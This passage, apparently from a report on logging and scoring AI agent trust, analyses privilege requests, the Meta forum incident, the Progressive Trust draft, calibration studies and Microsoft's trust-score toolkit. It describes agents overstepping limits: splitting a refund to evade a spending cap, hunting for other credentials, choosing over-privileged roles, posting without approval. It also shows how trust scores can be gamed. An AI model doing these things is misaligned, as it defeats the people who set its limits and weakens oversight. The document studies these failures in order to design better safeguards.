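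Letting users write rules in advance is not an easy fix either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with case-by-case approval and automated review. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the users' own rules blocked the least overreach. A human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

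Agents often act without a person reviewing the action. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

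On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several plans. A chart of actions without human approval would probably show a jump that week, even though the agents had not changed. Each approval event should therefore record who or what gave the approval (a person, a standing rule or an automated check) and whether it covers one action or all similar ones.

The retailer could also use the planted test, occasionally sending the employee in step 7 a request to refund €480 for a single €80 chair, with a dummy payment behind it. If employees approve most of these requests, their approval shouldn't add much to the agent's record.

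### Privilege requests

Security engineers judge privilege requests by the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job. Let *N* be the access that the task needs, *A* the access that the agent has authority to use, *R* the access it requests and *U* the access it uses. With "\\" meaning "without", there are three cases:

- The agent asks for access that it needs and lacks: *R* ⊆ *N* \\ *A*.
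- It asks for more than it needs: *R* \\ *N* is not empty.
- It uses access without asking: *U* \\ *A* is not empty.

*N* is the difficult one, because it depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the point that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. The tool's name is also too coarse a guide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, and details such as the recipient or the amount. Step 5 of the refund case concerns only the amount, since the agent already has the refund tool. Here are four things it could have done at that point:

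| Action | Kind | Suggested effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to refund €480 in this case only | Needed, if €480 is due | None |
| Ask for a permanent limit of €5,000 | Excessive | A small mark for the excess |
| Pay €200, €200 and €80 separately | Use without asking | A serious mark |
| Find an employee's login and pay €480 with it | Use without asking | A serious mark |

If the payment service checks each payment separately, it will accept all three split payments. The retailer will notice only if someone adds up the refunds for each case.

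Real agents do most of these things. Anthropic's 12% figure for missing credentials and access covers ordinary, needed requests. In one case of excess, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which the automated check blocked. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough. *FORTIS* (2026) found the same tendency under ordinary conditions, with no attacker involved.

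A temporary failure can trigger a request for greater privileges. If a tool times out, the agent may turn to a more powerful one when it only needed to try again. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate such failures and treat greater privileges as a last resort. The log should therefore record what the agent tried before it made the request.

Using a privilege without asking is worse than requesting it, because nobody gets the chance to refuse. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for access, began searching configuration files for other credentials.

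Sometimes an agent has a permission that the user never decided to grant. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes a Meta employee whose Muse agent reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She did not recall giving it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. A log that recorded only technical permissions would show nothing wrong. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to separate what an agent may technically do from what the user intended. The log should make the same distinction, and could do so by marking each permission as "default", "chosen by user" or "granted on request".

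### Why requests shouldn't cost points

Suppose the retailer deducts *r* points for every privilege request and *u* points for every unauthorised use that it detects, and it detects a share *d* of them. Asking costs *r*. Not asking costs *d* × *u* on average, so it is the cheaper choice whenever

*r* > *d* × *u*

Suppose a trust record deducts 5 points for each request for more privileges and 20 for each detected unauthorised use, and 20% of unauthorised uses are detected. An agent then loses 5 points by asking and an average of 4 by going ahead without permission. An agent that splits a €480 payment into three to stay under its spending limit would, on average, end up with a better score than one that asks for a higher limit.

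This matters even if the agent isn't trying to raise its score, because the retailer will tend to keep the prompts and models that score well, which will be those that ask less often. Some will avoid the penalty by quietly offering every customer €200, which is within the limit but less than some customers are owed.

So step 5 should not count against the agent. The agent tried the €480 payment before it asked, but that attempt belongs to step 4. The human's decision to pay only €80 doesn't show that the request was improper. If the retailer later finds that €480 was due, the record should show that the request was needed but refused. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring such false denials along with the burden on users.

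Rewarding requests would also be a mistake, because an agent could collect points by asking about everything, and each question takes some of the employee's attention. The retailer can track this burden as requests per case, separately from trust.

What the agent does after a refusal also matters. Suppose it offers the customer a €480 voucher instead. That is a sensible alternative if the employee objected only to a cash payment, but it evades the decision if the employee meant that €80 was enough. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. A log that stores only "denied" doesn't show which of these the user rejected.

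### The forum post at Meta

In March 2026, an agent inside Meta acted in a way that would barely show up in most of these counts. The Information, a technology news site, broke the story using internal messages and an incident report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, but that is probably the date of the coverage, because press reports place the incident in the week before.

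A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an incorrect answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the answer was meant only for the engineer. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

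The last two columns below are inferences from these reports.

| Event | Where a record would appear | Possible alarm |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks the agent to analyse a question | Agent's log | None |
| The agent posts its answer publicly | Agent's log, forum | Post without approval, before any exposure |
| An employee follows the advice | Access-control system | Wider access to sensitive data, as the exposure begins |
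| Unauthorised staff can reach the data | Data-access logs | First unauthorised access, if there was one, within the two hours |

The post was the earliest warning. If the agent needed approval to post, a simple rule could have caught it, because the log would show a post with no approver. If the agent already had permission, the call would look normal, and only a comparison with the engineer's request would show that the engineer had asked for an analysis, not a public reply. Inspecting the software beforehand might also have helped. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, which could reveal that the agent is able to post unprompted.

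Even so, if every unapproved forum post raised an alarm, most alarms would be unimportant, and a reviewer might well have ignored this one. Holding the post until the engineer approved it would have taken little effort, but the engineer might have approved it without checking the advice. The change in access rights is a much better trigger for an alarm, because wider access to sensitive data deserves attention whoever suggested it. But a person made that change, so a log of only the agent's actions would not include it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos of the safety company RAIDS AI says the agent didn't need privileged access, only a human who trusted its output.

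Srikumar and Nguyen cite the case as a reason for real-time monitoring and describe the agent as having exposed the data, though strictly an employee did that. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee could have avoided the incident by making other checks. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the post was labeled as AI-generated. The employee shares the blame, and Engadget reports that Meta's internal review found further, unspecified causes. But the agent also took an action when it posted in public, and nobody had approved it. The agent's record should contain an autonomy event for the unapproved post and a reliability event for the wrong advice, both linked to the incident, without attributing the whole breach to the agent.

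Most of the usual totals would not have helped. The agent may have run for only a minute or two, and the reports mention no interruptions, requests for access or pauses for clarification. The only unusual entry would have been a public post during an analysis task, and a reviewer would need the engineer's request logged alongside the post to recognise it as unusual.

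## Escalation and confidence: the Progressive Trust draft

Meta's agent posted its answer without asking, and the answer was wrong. A better agent would have recognised that it was unsure, or at least checked with the engineer first. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes scoring agents on both abilities and on three others. This Internet-Draft dates from 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Sato labels it "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for the June version lists it as an individual draft with no intended status.

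In this design, every action passes through a policy engine. Before acting, the agent declares how confident it is that the action is correct, what it is unsure about, and whether a human should decide. The engine then permits the action, refuses it or sends it to a human, and signs a log entry that the agent can't change. Sato argues that agents can therefore improve their scores only by behaving better. A companion draft, Sato's *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), covers what happens once a human is involved.

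### The five scores

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The weights are defaults for combining the five into one figure.

| Score | Definition | Source events | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Match between declared confidence and the engine's decisions | Each attempted action, with its confidence and result | "Rolling mean calibration error", built from graded signals | 0.30 |
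| Judgment | Quality of the escalations that the agent starts | Each escalation and the human's decision | Graded signals | 0.25 |
| Effectiveness | Share of sessions that reach their declared goal | Session closures and the reason for each | Goals reached / sessions, with extra weight for sessions of 10 or more iterations | 0.20 |
| Precision | How rarely the agent has to undo its own actions | Reversals and all completed changes | 1 − min(1, *c* / 0.05) | 0.15 |
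| Adaptability | Share of refusals followed by a successful retry in the same session | Refusals and what the agent did next | Successful retries / refusals, refined by graded signals | 0.10 |

Only precision has a complete formula. It uses the share of completed changes that the agent reverses, and the score is zero if that share is 5% or more. People can exempt reversals with an outside cause, such as bad weather. Sato's worked example gives a precision score of 0.90 to an agent that reverses one change in 47, or about 2.1%, but the formula gives 0.57.

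The graded signals run from "strongly positive" to "strongly negative", but the draft doesn't assign them numbers. Two operators could therefore follow the draft correctly and compute different scores from the same log.

### Decay and authority

A new agent starts at 0.5 on every score. Without new evidence, a high score sinks back towards 0.5, because an agent that did well six months ago may not do well now. The half-life *H* is 60 days for self-assessment, 45 for judgment and adaptability, and 30 for effectiveness and precision. After *H* days, at least half of the distance to 0.5 must have gone. The draft leaves the exact curve open, but this one would qualify, with *s* as the last score and *t* as the number of idle days:

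current score = 0.5 + (*s* − 0.5) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

A judgment score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days.

The draft contradicts itself about scores below 0.5. It prohibits any score from rising without new evidence, yet it also has low scores drift up towards 0.5. If they do drift up, an agent that a retailer switches off with a judgment score of 0.3 will have a score of 0.4 after 45 days, although it has done nothing in that time.

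Agents have one of three levels of authority. The software may recommend a higher level only if all five scores pass their thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the last 30 days contain no strongly negative signal. A person must then sign the increase, and operators can't disable this requirement. A score can meet the 20-session minimum with little evidence. The agent in Sato's example earns its recommendation after 30 sessions with a judgment score of 0.88 that rests on three escalations.

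The Progressive Trust draft lets operators automate a reduction in an agent's authority only when the software rates the reduction as advisory. After a serious failure, such as a policy violation, a person has to approve the reduction. The draft's introduction instead describes automatic reductions in response to strongly negative signals. The introduction's version is safer, since a person can restore the authority later.

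The rule that only a human may raise authority also has a gap. Operators can write policies that depend on the scores, and one of the draft's examples lets an agent read health data once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgment score 0.70. A human must already have signed a mandate that covers health data, so Sato regards the thresholds as a condition on using existing authority. But the agent can do more once it reaches them, and no human has to review it at that point. If the retailer signs a €500 mandate and makes refunds above €200 depend on the score, it should treat that signature as the decision to raise the limit. The draft offers no evidence that agents with high scores cause fewer incidents.

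### Calibration in numbers

If an agent states 90% confidence in each of ten refund decisions and gets seven right, its success rate is 70% and its calibration gap is 20 points.

The Brier score measures the same thing case by case. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.07 + 2.43) / 10 = 0.25

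A lower score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. If the agent had declared 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21. If it had declared 50% each time, it would have scored 0.25 and given the retailer no information, so this agent's confident claims are no more useful than that.

Ten claims made with 90% confidence are weak evidence, because an agent that is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer of them right about 7% of the time. If only 70 of 100 such claims are correct, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

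Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix if the agent has good discrimination. If its "90%" claims are right 70% of the time, the retailer can read "90%" as 70%. An agent that reports 90% for everything is much less useful, because adjusting that number won't help the retailer choose which refunds to check.

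### Permission is not correctness

The self-assessment score compares the agent's declared confidence with the policy engine's decision. When the agent declares confidence of 80% or more, a permit is a strong positive signal and a refusal is a strong negative one. The signals are milder between 60% and 79%, and neutral below 60%. Sato defines declared confidence as certainty that the action is correct, but the engine only checks whether the rules allow the action.

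Here is how the draft would treat some actions from the refund case if the agent declared 90% confidence in each and €480 was really due.

| Action | Engine | Right action? | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund €480 | Refuses, because the limit is €200 | Right amount, but over the limit | Strongly negative |
| Refund €80 | Permits | No | Strongly positive |
| Email another customer's address | Permits | No | Strongly positive |

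If the engine sent the €480 request to a human instead of refusing it, the signal would be neutral. Either way, the score mainly measures how well the agent predicts what it is allowed to do. This is useful because an agent that often expects approval and is refused has misunderstood its rules. But the score doesn't measure whether the agent's refunds are right. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) uses a much stricter test for a customer-service agent, in which partial completion, wrong details and skipped confirmations all count as failure. For refunds, the retailer would have to add the outcome later, once it knows what the customer was owed.

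The draft also describes the calculation in three incompatible ways: as a correlation, as a calibration error and as a set of graded signals. The same agent could look excellent on the first, poor on the second and average on the third. For example, an agent might declare 95% confidence for five actions that the engine permits and 85% for five that it refuses. The correlation is a perfect 1, because every permitted action had the higher figure. Calibration is poor, because the engine refused every action declared at 85%, and the average gap between declared confidence and outcome is 45 points. The graded signals cancel out, with five strongly positive and five strongly negative.

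Worse, the graded signals reward exaggeration. Suppose, for illustration, that they are worth +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, and that an action has a 60% chance of getting through. An agent that honestly declares 60% gets +1 if the action gets through and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.2. If it declares 80%, it gets +2 or −2, and the average doubles to 0.4. Under the Brier score, the honest declaration does better, with an average penalty of 0.24 against 0.28 for declaring 80%. Statisticians call a score that favors honest probabilities in this way a proper scoring rule. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that researchers have already trained language models with a Brier reward for their stated confidence, so the draft could adopt an existing rule.

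### How confident agents are in practice

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
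| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were also poor at separating successful tasks from failed ones, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.58. Across all methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher. Comparing models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

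Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced the average calibration gap from 42 to 30 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the new prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a statistical correction of the original estimates worked far better. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed tasks, which suggests the reviewers detected some real faults, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

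The researchers chose hard tasks, which tend to make any agent look overconfident, so a 40-point gap is unlikely on simple refunds. Newer models may also do better. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models on both their benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on the airline customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant questions.

It also matters when an agent states its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five openly available models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded in only 31% of cases. Their confidence at that point barely separated successes from failures, with an AUROC of about 0.60. By the last step it separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.85, but the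 average calibration gap was still 34 points. So confidence can rank outcomes well and still be poorly calibrated in practice, as well as in invented examples.

Li and colleagues think early confidence is not very informative because agents often switch to a different line of search, and the early figure refers to the one they abandoned. Mid-task confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where early steps are harder to undo. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that self-reported confidence is useful for ranking but needs correction before it can be used as a probability.

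The log should therefore record when the agent stated a confidence figure and which claim the figure refers to. A 90% stated before the refund agent has opened the customer's photos shouldn't go in the same group as one stated afterwards.

### Grading an escalation

The judgment score grades each escalation by the human's response.

| What happens | Signal |
|---|---|
| The human stops the action | Strongly positive |
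| The human redirects the agent to a better action | Positive |
| The human approves after 30 seconds or more | Positive |
| The human approves in under 30 seconds | Mildly negative |
| Nobody answers an escalation marked "required" | Strongly negative |
| Policy forced the escalation | Neutral |
| The agent repeatedly flags uncertainty without escalating | Mildly negative |

In step 6 of the refund case, the agent referred the complaint to an employee with 90% confidence that €480 was due, and in step 7 the employee approved €80. This looks like a redirect, which is a positive signal, but the signal can change with the design of the employee's screen even when the agent does the same thing. If the screen offers only "approve" and "stop", the employee has to stop the €480 refund and enter €80 separately, and the signal becomes strongly positive. If the employee can edit the amount and press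 "approve", and this takes 20 seconds, the signal is mildly negative.

The 90% claim needs a separate entry that stays pending until someone has established the right amount. Scoring it earlier can make a good agent look overconfident, as Rabanser and colleagues found when wrong answer keys counted against agents that had solved the task.

Step 6 is also weak evidence of the agent's judgment, because the payment service had already blocked the €480 and the agent couldn't have paid it alone. A doubtful refund of €150, which the agent could have paid without asking, would be a better test.

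**Did approval make the question unnecessary?** Suppose the human had approved €480. It would be tempting to conclude that the agent had wasted the employee's time, but that judges the question by its answer. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) frames the choice in terms of two costs: the cost of an error, *c*ₑ, and the cost of a human's time, *c*ₕ. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, and the human reliably catches mistakes, asking is worthwhile when

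(1 − *p*) × *c*ₑ > *c*ₕ

Suppose a wrong refund costs €400 and a review costs €4. At 90% confidence, acting alone costs €40 on average, ten times the cost of a review. The agent should ask for review every time, even though the human will approve about nine in ten of these refunds. It should act alone only above 99% confidence. If a wrong refund cost €10 instead, it could act alone above 60%.

This rule works only if *p* is accurate. An overconfident agent that puts its chance of being right at 99.5% when it is really 90% will pay without asking, and an underconfident one will refer cases to the employee that it could have settled itself.

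The draft gets this partly right, because it counts an ordinary approval as positive. Its weak point is the 30-second rule, which Sato includes to stop agents from collecting credit for trivial questions. A quick approval may mean that the question was trivial, but the employee may also have approved out of habit, or the agent may have explained an important case unusually well. An agent could also get round the rule by sending requests that take a minute to read.

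The penalty for unanswered escalations is harder to defend, because the failure to respond belongs in the operator's record. An agent that correctly asks for help at 3 a.m., when the retailer has no staff on duty, gets a strongly negative signal. That signal triggers a recommendation to reduce the agent's authority and blocks any increase for 30 days.

### Escalations that never happened

The judgment score can detect a missed escalation only if the agent flagged uncertainty, so it misses cases where the agent is confidently wrong and flags nothing.

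In a hypothetical month, the refund agent handles 1,000 cases, 80 of which need a human. It escalates 50 of those and flags uncertainty in five of the 30 it misses. The draft records 50 mostly positive signals and a few mildly negative ones, so the agent appears to have excellent judgment despite the 30 missed cases. If the operator removes the uncertainty flags from the agent's prompt, its score will rise even though its behaviour gets worse.

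*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, lists under-escalation, over-escalation and miscalibrated confidence separately. Good calibration makes good escalation possible, but an agent can correctly judge that it is unsure and still go ahead without escalating.

The draft's own log is one source of evidence about some missed escalations. Before every action, the agent states whether it thinks a human should decide, and the engine sometimes forces an escalation regardless. If the agent saw no need for a human and the human then stopped the action, the agent would have made a mistake without the policy. The score ignores this evidence because the draft treats all forced escalations as neutral.

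Human takeovers are another possible trace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service and separates chats that an algorithm handed to a human from chats in which a worker stepped in first. A worker who steps in may have spotted a case that the agent should have referred, or may only have been impatient. For the remaining cases, the retailer needs to audit a random sample of refunds that nobody escalated. Only 30 of these 950 cases are misses, so a sample of 100 would contain about three on average and give only a rough estimate.

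### Retrying after a refusal

When the engine refuses an action, it tells the agent which parts of its reasoning would produce a different result if changed. The agent can then acknowledge the refusal and submit a revised attempt. A successful retry is positive, stopping is neutral, and repeating the request unchanged is negative.

So the draft discourages blind repetition but rewards persistence that works, even when the agent is evading a limit. For example, the agent might get around its limit by splitting the refused €480 refund into three smaller payments. Its adaptability score rises because the retry succeeded, and its effectiveness score rises because the session reached its goal. Its self-assessment score rises with each of the three payments if it declared high confidence. Precision stays high because nobody reversed anything, and judgment doesn't change if the agent expressed no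 doubt.

The draft defines adaptability as the share of refusals followed by a successful retry. An agent that instead stops and explains the limit to the customer gets no credit and may lower its score. If an agent meets ten refusals, retries successfully after six and rightly accepts the other four, it scores 0.6.

No operator will foresee every workaround, so the score should reflect why the engine refused. If the order number was missing, the agent should supply it and try again. If the amount exceeded the agent's authority, the agent should stop or ask a human, and a later success without human approval should trigger a review instead of earning credit.

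### When the user's trust is miscalibrated

So far, calibration has meant the match between an agent's confidence and its results. Researchers also use "trust calibration" for the match between a user's trust and how much trust the system deserves. Either can be good while the other is poor. An agent may be right 90% of the time when it declares 90% confidence, while an employee who dislikes it rejects half of those claims. Another employee may know that a different agent is right only 70% of the time when it declares 90%, and rely on it accordingly.

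Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that tries to measure this second kind of calibration as people use it. The system, called CRiDiT, keeps two scores between 0 and 1. *H* estimates the user's trust, mainly from whether the user accepts each answer and partly from ratings. *M* estimates the system's trustworthiness. The gap is

Δ = *H* − *M*

A gap above a set threshold means over-trust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold means under-trust. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

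Fifteen people used the chatbot for 144 recorded steps. A researcher planted faults in some answers and corrected others without telling the users. The users' trust often failed to respond. *H* did not change after 16 of the 25 planted faults. A standard warning to check the output carefully also left *H* unchanged on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where it appeared alone.

The study can't show how often people over-trust chatbots, because researchers set *M* by hand. They started it at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began in "under-trust". Some of the recorded over-trust also came from a delay in the software. *M* dropped as soon as the researcher planted a fault, but *H*, the user's trust, could change only after the user had read and rated the answer. In one legal session, the gap between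 them jumped to 0.384 when the fault was planted and fell to 0.158 one step later, when the user's rating came in.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't reduce the two sides to a single difference, because the difference doesn't show which side is wrong. The same problem arises in step 7, where the employee overruled a claim the agent made with 90% confidence. If €480 was due, and the agent's 90% claims usually prove right, the employee trusted the agent too little. If €80 was due, the employee caught a mistake. The retailer can tell these cases apart only if the log records the agent's claim, the employee's decision and the eventual outcome as three separate events.

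## From events to a score: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Once the claim, the decision and the outcome are in the log, the retailer still has to decide how much each event should count. The Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) announced in April, does this with a trust score from 0 to 1000. The toolkit has seven packages that apply established methods from network security and operations to AI agents. One of them, AgentMesh, computes the score. Microsoft's *AgentMesh* page describes it as a public preview whose interfaces may still change.

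### The formula

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* computes the score as a weighted average of four components, each of which also runs from 0 to 1000:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

A component scores 1000 if nothing has gone wrong, and each bad event subtracts a fixed number of points. The last column shows that number multiplied by the component's weight.

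| Component | Event | Loss in component | Loss in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Policy violation | 50 | 17.5 |
| Task success | Failed task | 100 | 25 |
| Behaviour | Detected anomaly, such as a burst of activity | 200 | 50 |
| Behaviour | Quarantine | 500 | 125 |
| Identity | Expired credentials | 200 | 30 |
| Identity | No registered identity | 300 | 45 |
| Identity | Unverified sponsor (the person accountable for the agent) | 100 | 15 |

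A score of 900 or more puts an agent in the top tier, "Verified Partner", with full access. The lower tiers are Trusted (700–899), Standard (500–699), Probationary (300–499) and Untrusted (below 300). A Probationary agent can do little but read, and the software blocks or isolates an Untrusted agent.

The guide's own sample doesn't follow the formula. It lists components of 900, 700, 650 and 800 and a total of 750, but

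0.35 × 900 + 0.25 × 700 + 0.25 × 650 + 0.15 × 800 = 772.5

Microsoft limits how fast a score can rise, so the stored total might lag behind the components, or the mismatch may just be a mistake. Both figures fall in the Trusted tier.

Suppose the refund agent has perfect component scores, and the retailer logs the €480 attempt as a policy violation and the reopened case as a failed task. The agent loses 42.5 points, which leaves it with 957.5, still in the top tier. The leaked address, the only event that exposed a customer's data, doesn't lower the score unless a person or a detector notices it.

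Oddly, a failed task lowers an agent's score more than a policy violation does. If the agent can finish a case only by breaking a rule, it loses 17.5 points for breaking the rule and 25 for leaving the case unfinished. The guide also counts production tasks three times, so a failure in live work may lower the score by 75. Often this won't matter, because the toolkit's policy engine blocks forbidden actions and the task then fails anyway. But operators can set a policy to warn instead of block, and a retailer that keeps its best-scoring prompts would then tend to keep those that lead the agent to break rules to finish tasks.

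Fixed penalties also don't depend on how much work an agent does. An agent loses 150 points for six failed refunds whether it attempted 400 (a 1.5% failure rate) or 40 (15%). After ten failures the component is at zero, and an eleventh doesn't lower it further. Microsoft also describes compliance and task success as ratios, but gives no formula for combining a ratio with a fixed penalty.

### A top score with no identity

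Because the score is an average, good components make up for bad ones. An agent with expired credentials, no registered identity and an unverified sponsor has an identity component of 400. If everything else is perfect, it scores

0.35 × 1000 + 0.25 × 1000 + 0.25 × 1000 + 0.15 × 400 = 910

That makes it a Verified Partner whom nobody has verified.

The other components have the same problem. An agent whose policy violations have reduced its compliance to zero can still score 650, above the 600 it needs to send email under the guide's "moderate" settings. If it also fails every task and has no identity, but the anomaly detector flags nothing, it scores 310, which makes it Probationary rather than Untrusted.

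The toolkit has other checks that should stop most of these agents. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, makes credentials expire after 15 minutes by default, and an expired credential fails validation whatever the agent's score. It also recommends verifying an agent's sponsor before the agent rises above the Standard tier. When one agent creates another, it can cap the new agent's score.

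Agents must also complete a handshake before they work together. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) describes software that first checks that the other agent is registered and active, and that its signature matches the registered key. The software then checks the agent's score in the registry, not its self-reported score, and by default requires at least 700. The agent with a score of 910 would fail the registry check. An unregistered agent should also start at 200 under the calibration guide, so it could not have reached 910 overnight.

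These gates protect the retailer only if the score can't override them. Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* includes a sample policy whose highest-priority rule allows anything a Verified Partner asks for. In the sample policy of another Microsoft tutorial, *Trust and Identity*, the rule "allow at 900 or above" comes before the rule that requires human approval for access to personal data. If the software stops at the first matching rule, agents that score 900 or above skip the approval. A retailer that copies these samples should put the approval rule first.

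### Averages and hard limits

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, advises against linear averages for this reason, recommending that weak evidence of identity dominate the total even when everything else is good. AGTP is a proposed network protocol for agents. The specification, also called AGTP-TRUST, is an individual Internet-Draft that specifies how to publish a trust score but not how to compute one.

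Replacing the average with another formula isn't enough, though. A common alternative multiplies the components together, each raised to the power of its weight. The agent without an identity would then get 1000 × 0.4^0.15, or about 872, which still makes it Trusted because identity has so little weight. Taking the lowest component gives 400, which is more sensible here. But then the lowest component sets the whole score, even when the weakness is minor, and improving the other three doesn't raise it.

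Combining fixed requirements with a score works better. Some conditions should be requirements outside the score, such as a valid credential, a known owner and a hard limit on each payment. Even a perfect refund record doesn't make up for not knowing who owns the agent. The retailer can then average the things that do trade off against each other, such as speed and the rate of minor errors.

Even a sensible average loses information. Under Microsoft's formula, ten policy violations lower the score by 175 points, as do seven failed tasks, so two otherwise perfect agents could both score 825. The retailer might reasonably stop the agent that broke ten rules and give more work, under supervision, to the one that failed seven tasks, but it can tell them apart only if it can still see the score's components.

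In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Schachter describes the trust system he built for his own agents, which goes further and keeps a separate score for each kind of task. His early prototypes used one score per agent, and agents that had earned trust on routine work began taking new and risky actions without asking. With separate scores, the refund agent would have one for deciding amounts and another for writing emails, and the exposed address would lower only the email score.

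He also scores approvals by how much of the draft the user rewrites. An approval without edits counts as a full success. If the user rewrites 16–40% of the draft, the approval counts as 0.3 of a success, and above 70% it counts as half a failure. Before he added this, agents were earning autonomy with drafts that he was quietly fixing. The amount of edited text would be a poor measure for refunds, though, since €480 and €80 differ by one character.

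### Which formula is current?

The two draft specifications average five components: policy compliance (weighted 0.25), security (0.25), output quality (0.20), use of resources (0.15) and dealings with other agents (0.15). These differ from the four components in the calibration guide. The *Trust and Identity* tutorial has another list, with weights that add up to only 0.85. If those weights are applied as written, a perfect agent would score 850 and could never reach the top tier. Microsoft describes the method in the toolkit's TypeScript package as "Bayesian trust scoring".

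The tier boundaries also differ between documents. An agent with 450 points is Probationary in the guide but Standard in the tutorial on advanced monitoring. In that tutorial, agents are also revoked below 300, although the Probationary tier, for agents "under observation", extends down to 200.

Both specifications require every version of the software to conform to them, which suggests that the five components are the intended design. But the documentation also includes the four-part guide, and Microsoft's *Changelog* is an empty placeholder, so it doesn't show which formula replaced the other. An operator who relies on the score should check the code they run and store the formula's version with every score.

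The choice makes a practical difference. The five-part version updates each component with a moving average, in which the newest signal gets a tenth of the weight:

new component = 0.9 × old component + 0.1 × signal

A good signal is worth 1000 and a bad one 0. For an agent with a perfect record, a policy violation lowers compliance from 1000 to 900 and the total by 25 points. Each later success then removes a tenth of the remaining penalty. Less than half of the penalty is left after seven successes, and about a tenth after 22.

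The complete example in Microsoft's tutorial records a success after every successful tool call, and each success raises compliance as well as quality. The refund agent makes about seven tool calls per case, so handling one ordinary complaint could recover half of the points it lost for a policy violation. Under the guide, it would regain 10 points a day.

### How fast to forget

Most schemes also lower an agent's score when it does nothing. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts with a score of 900 out of 1000, or 0.9 out of 1, after it has been idle for a long weekend of 62 hours and after 30 days.

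| Scheme | Rule | After 62 hours | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's guide | 2 points a day after the first week | 900 | 854 |
| Microsoft's specification | 2 points an hour, but never below 100 | 776 | 100 |
| Nomotic | 0.01 an hour towards 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schachter | After a week, shrinks the evidence by 5% a day | 0.9 | 0.9, with more uncertainty |

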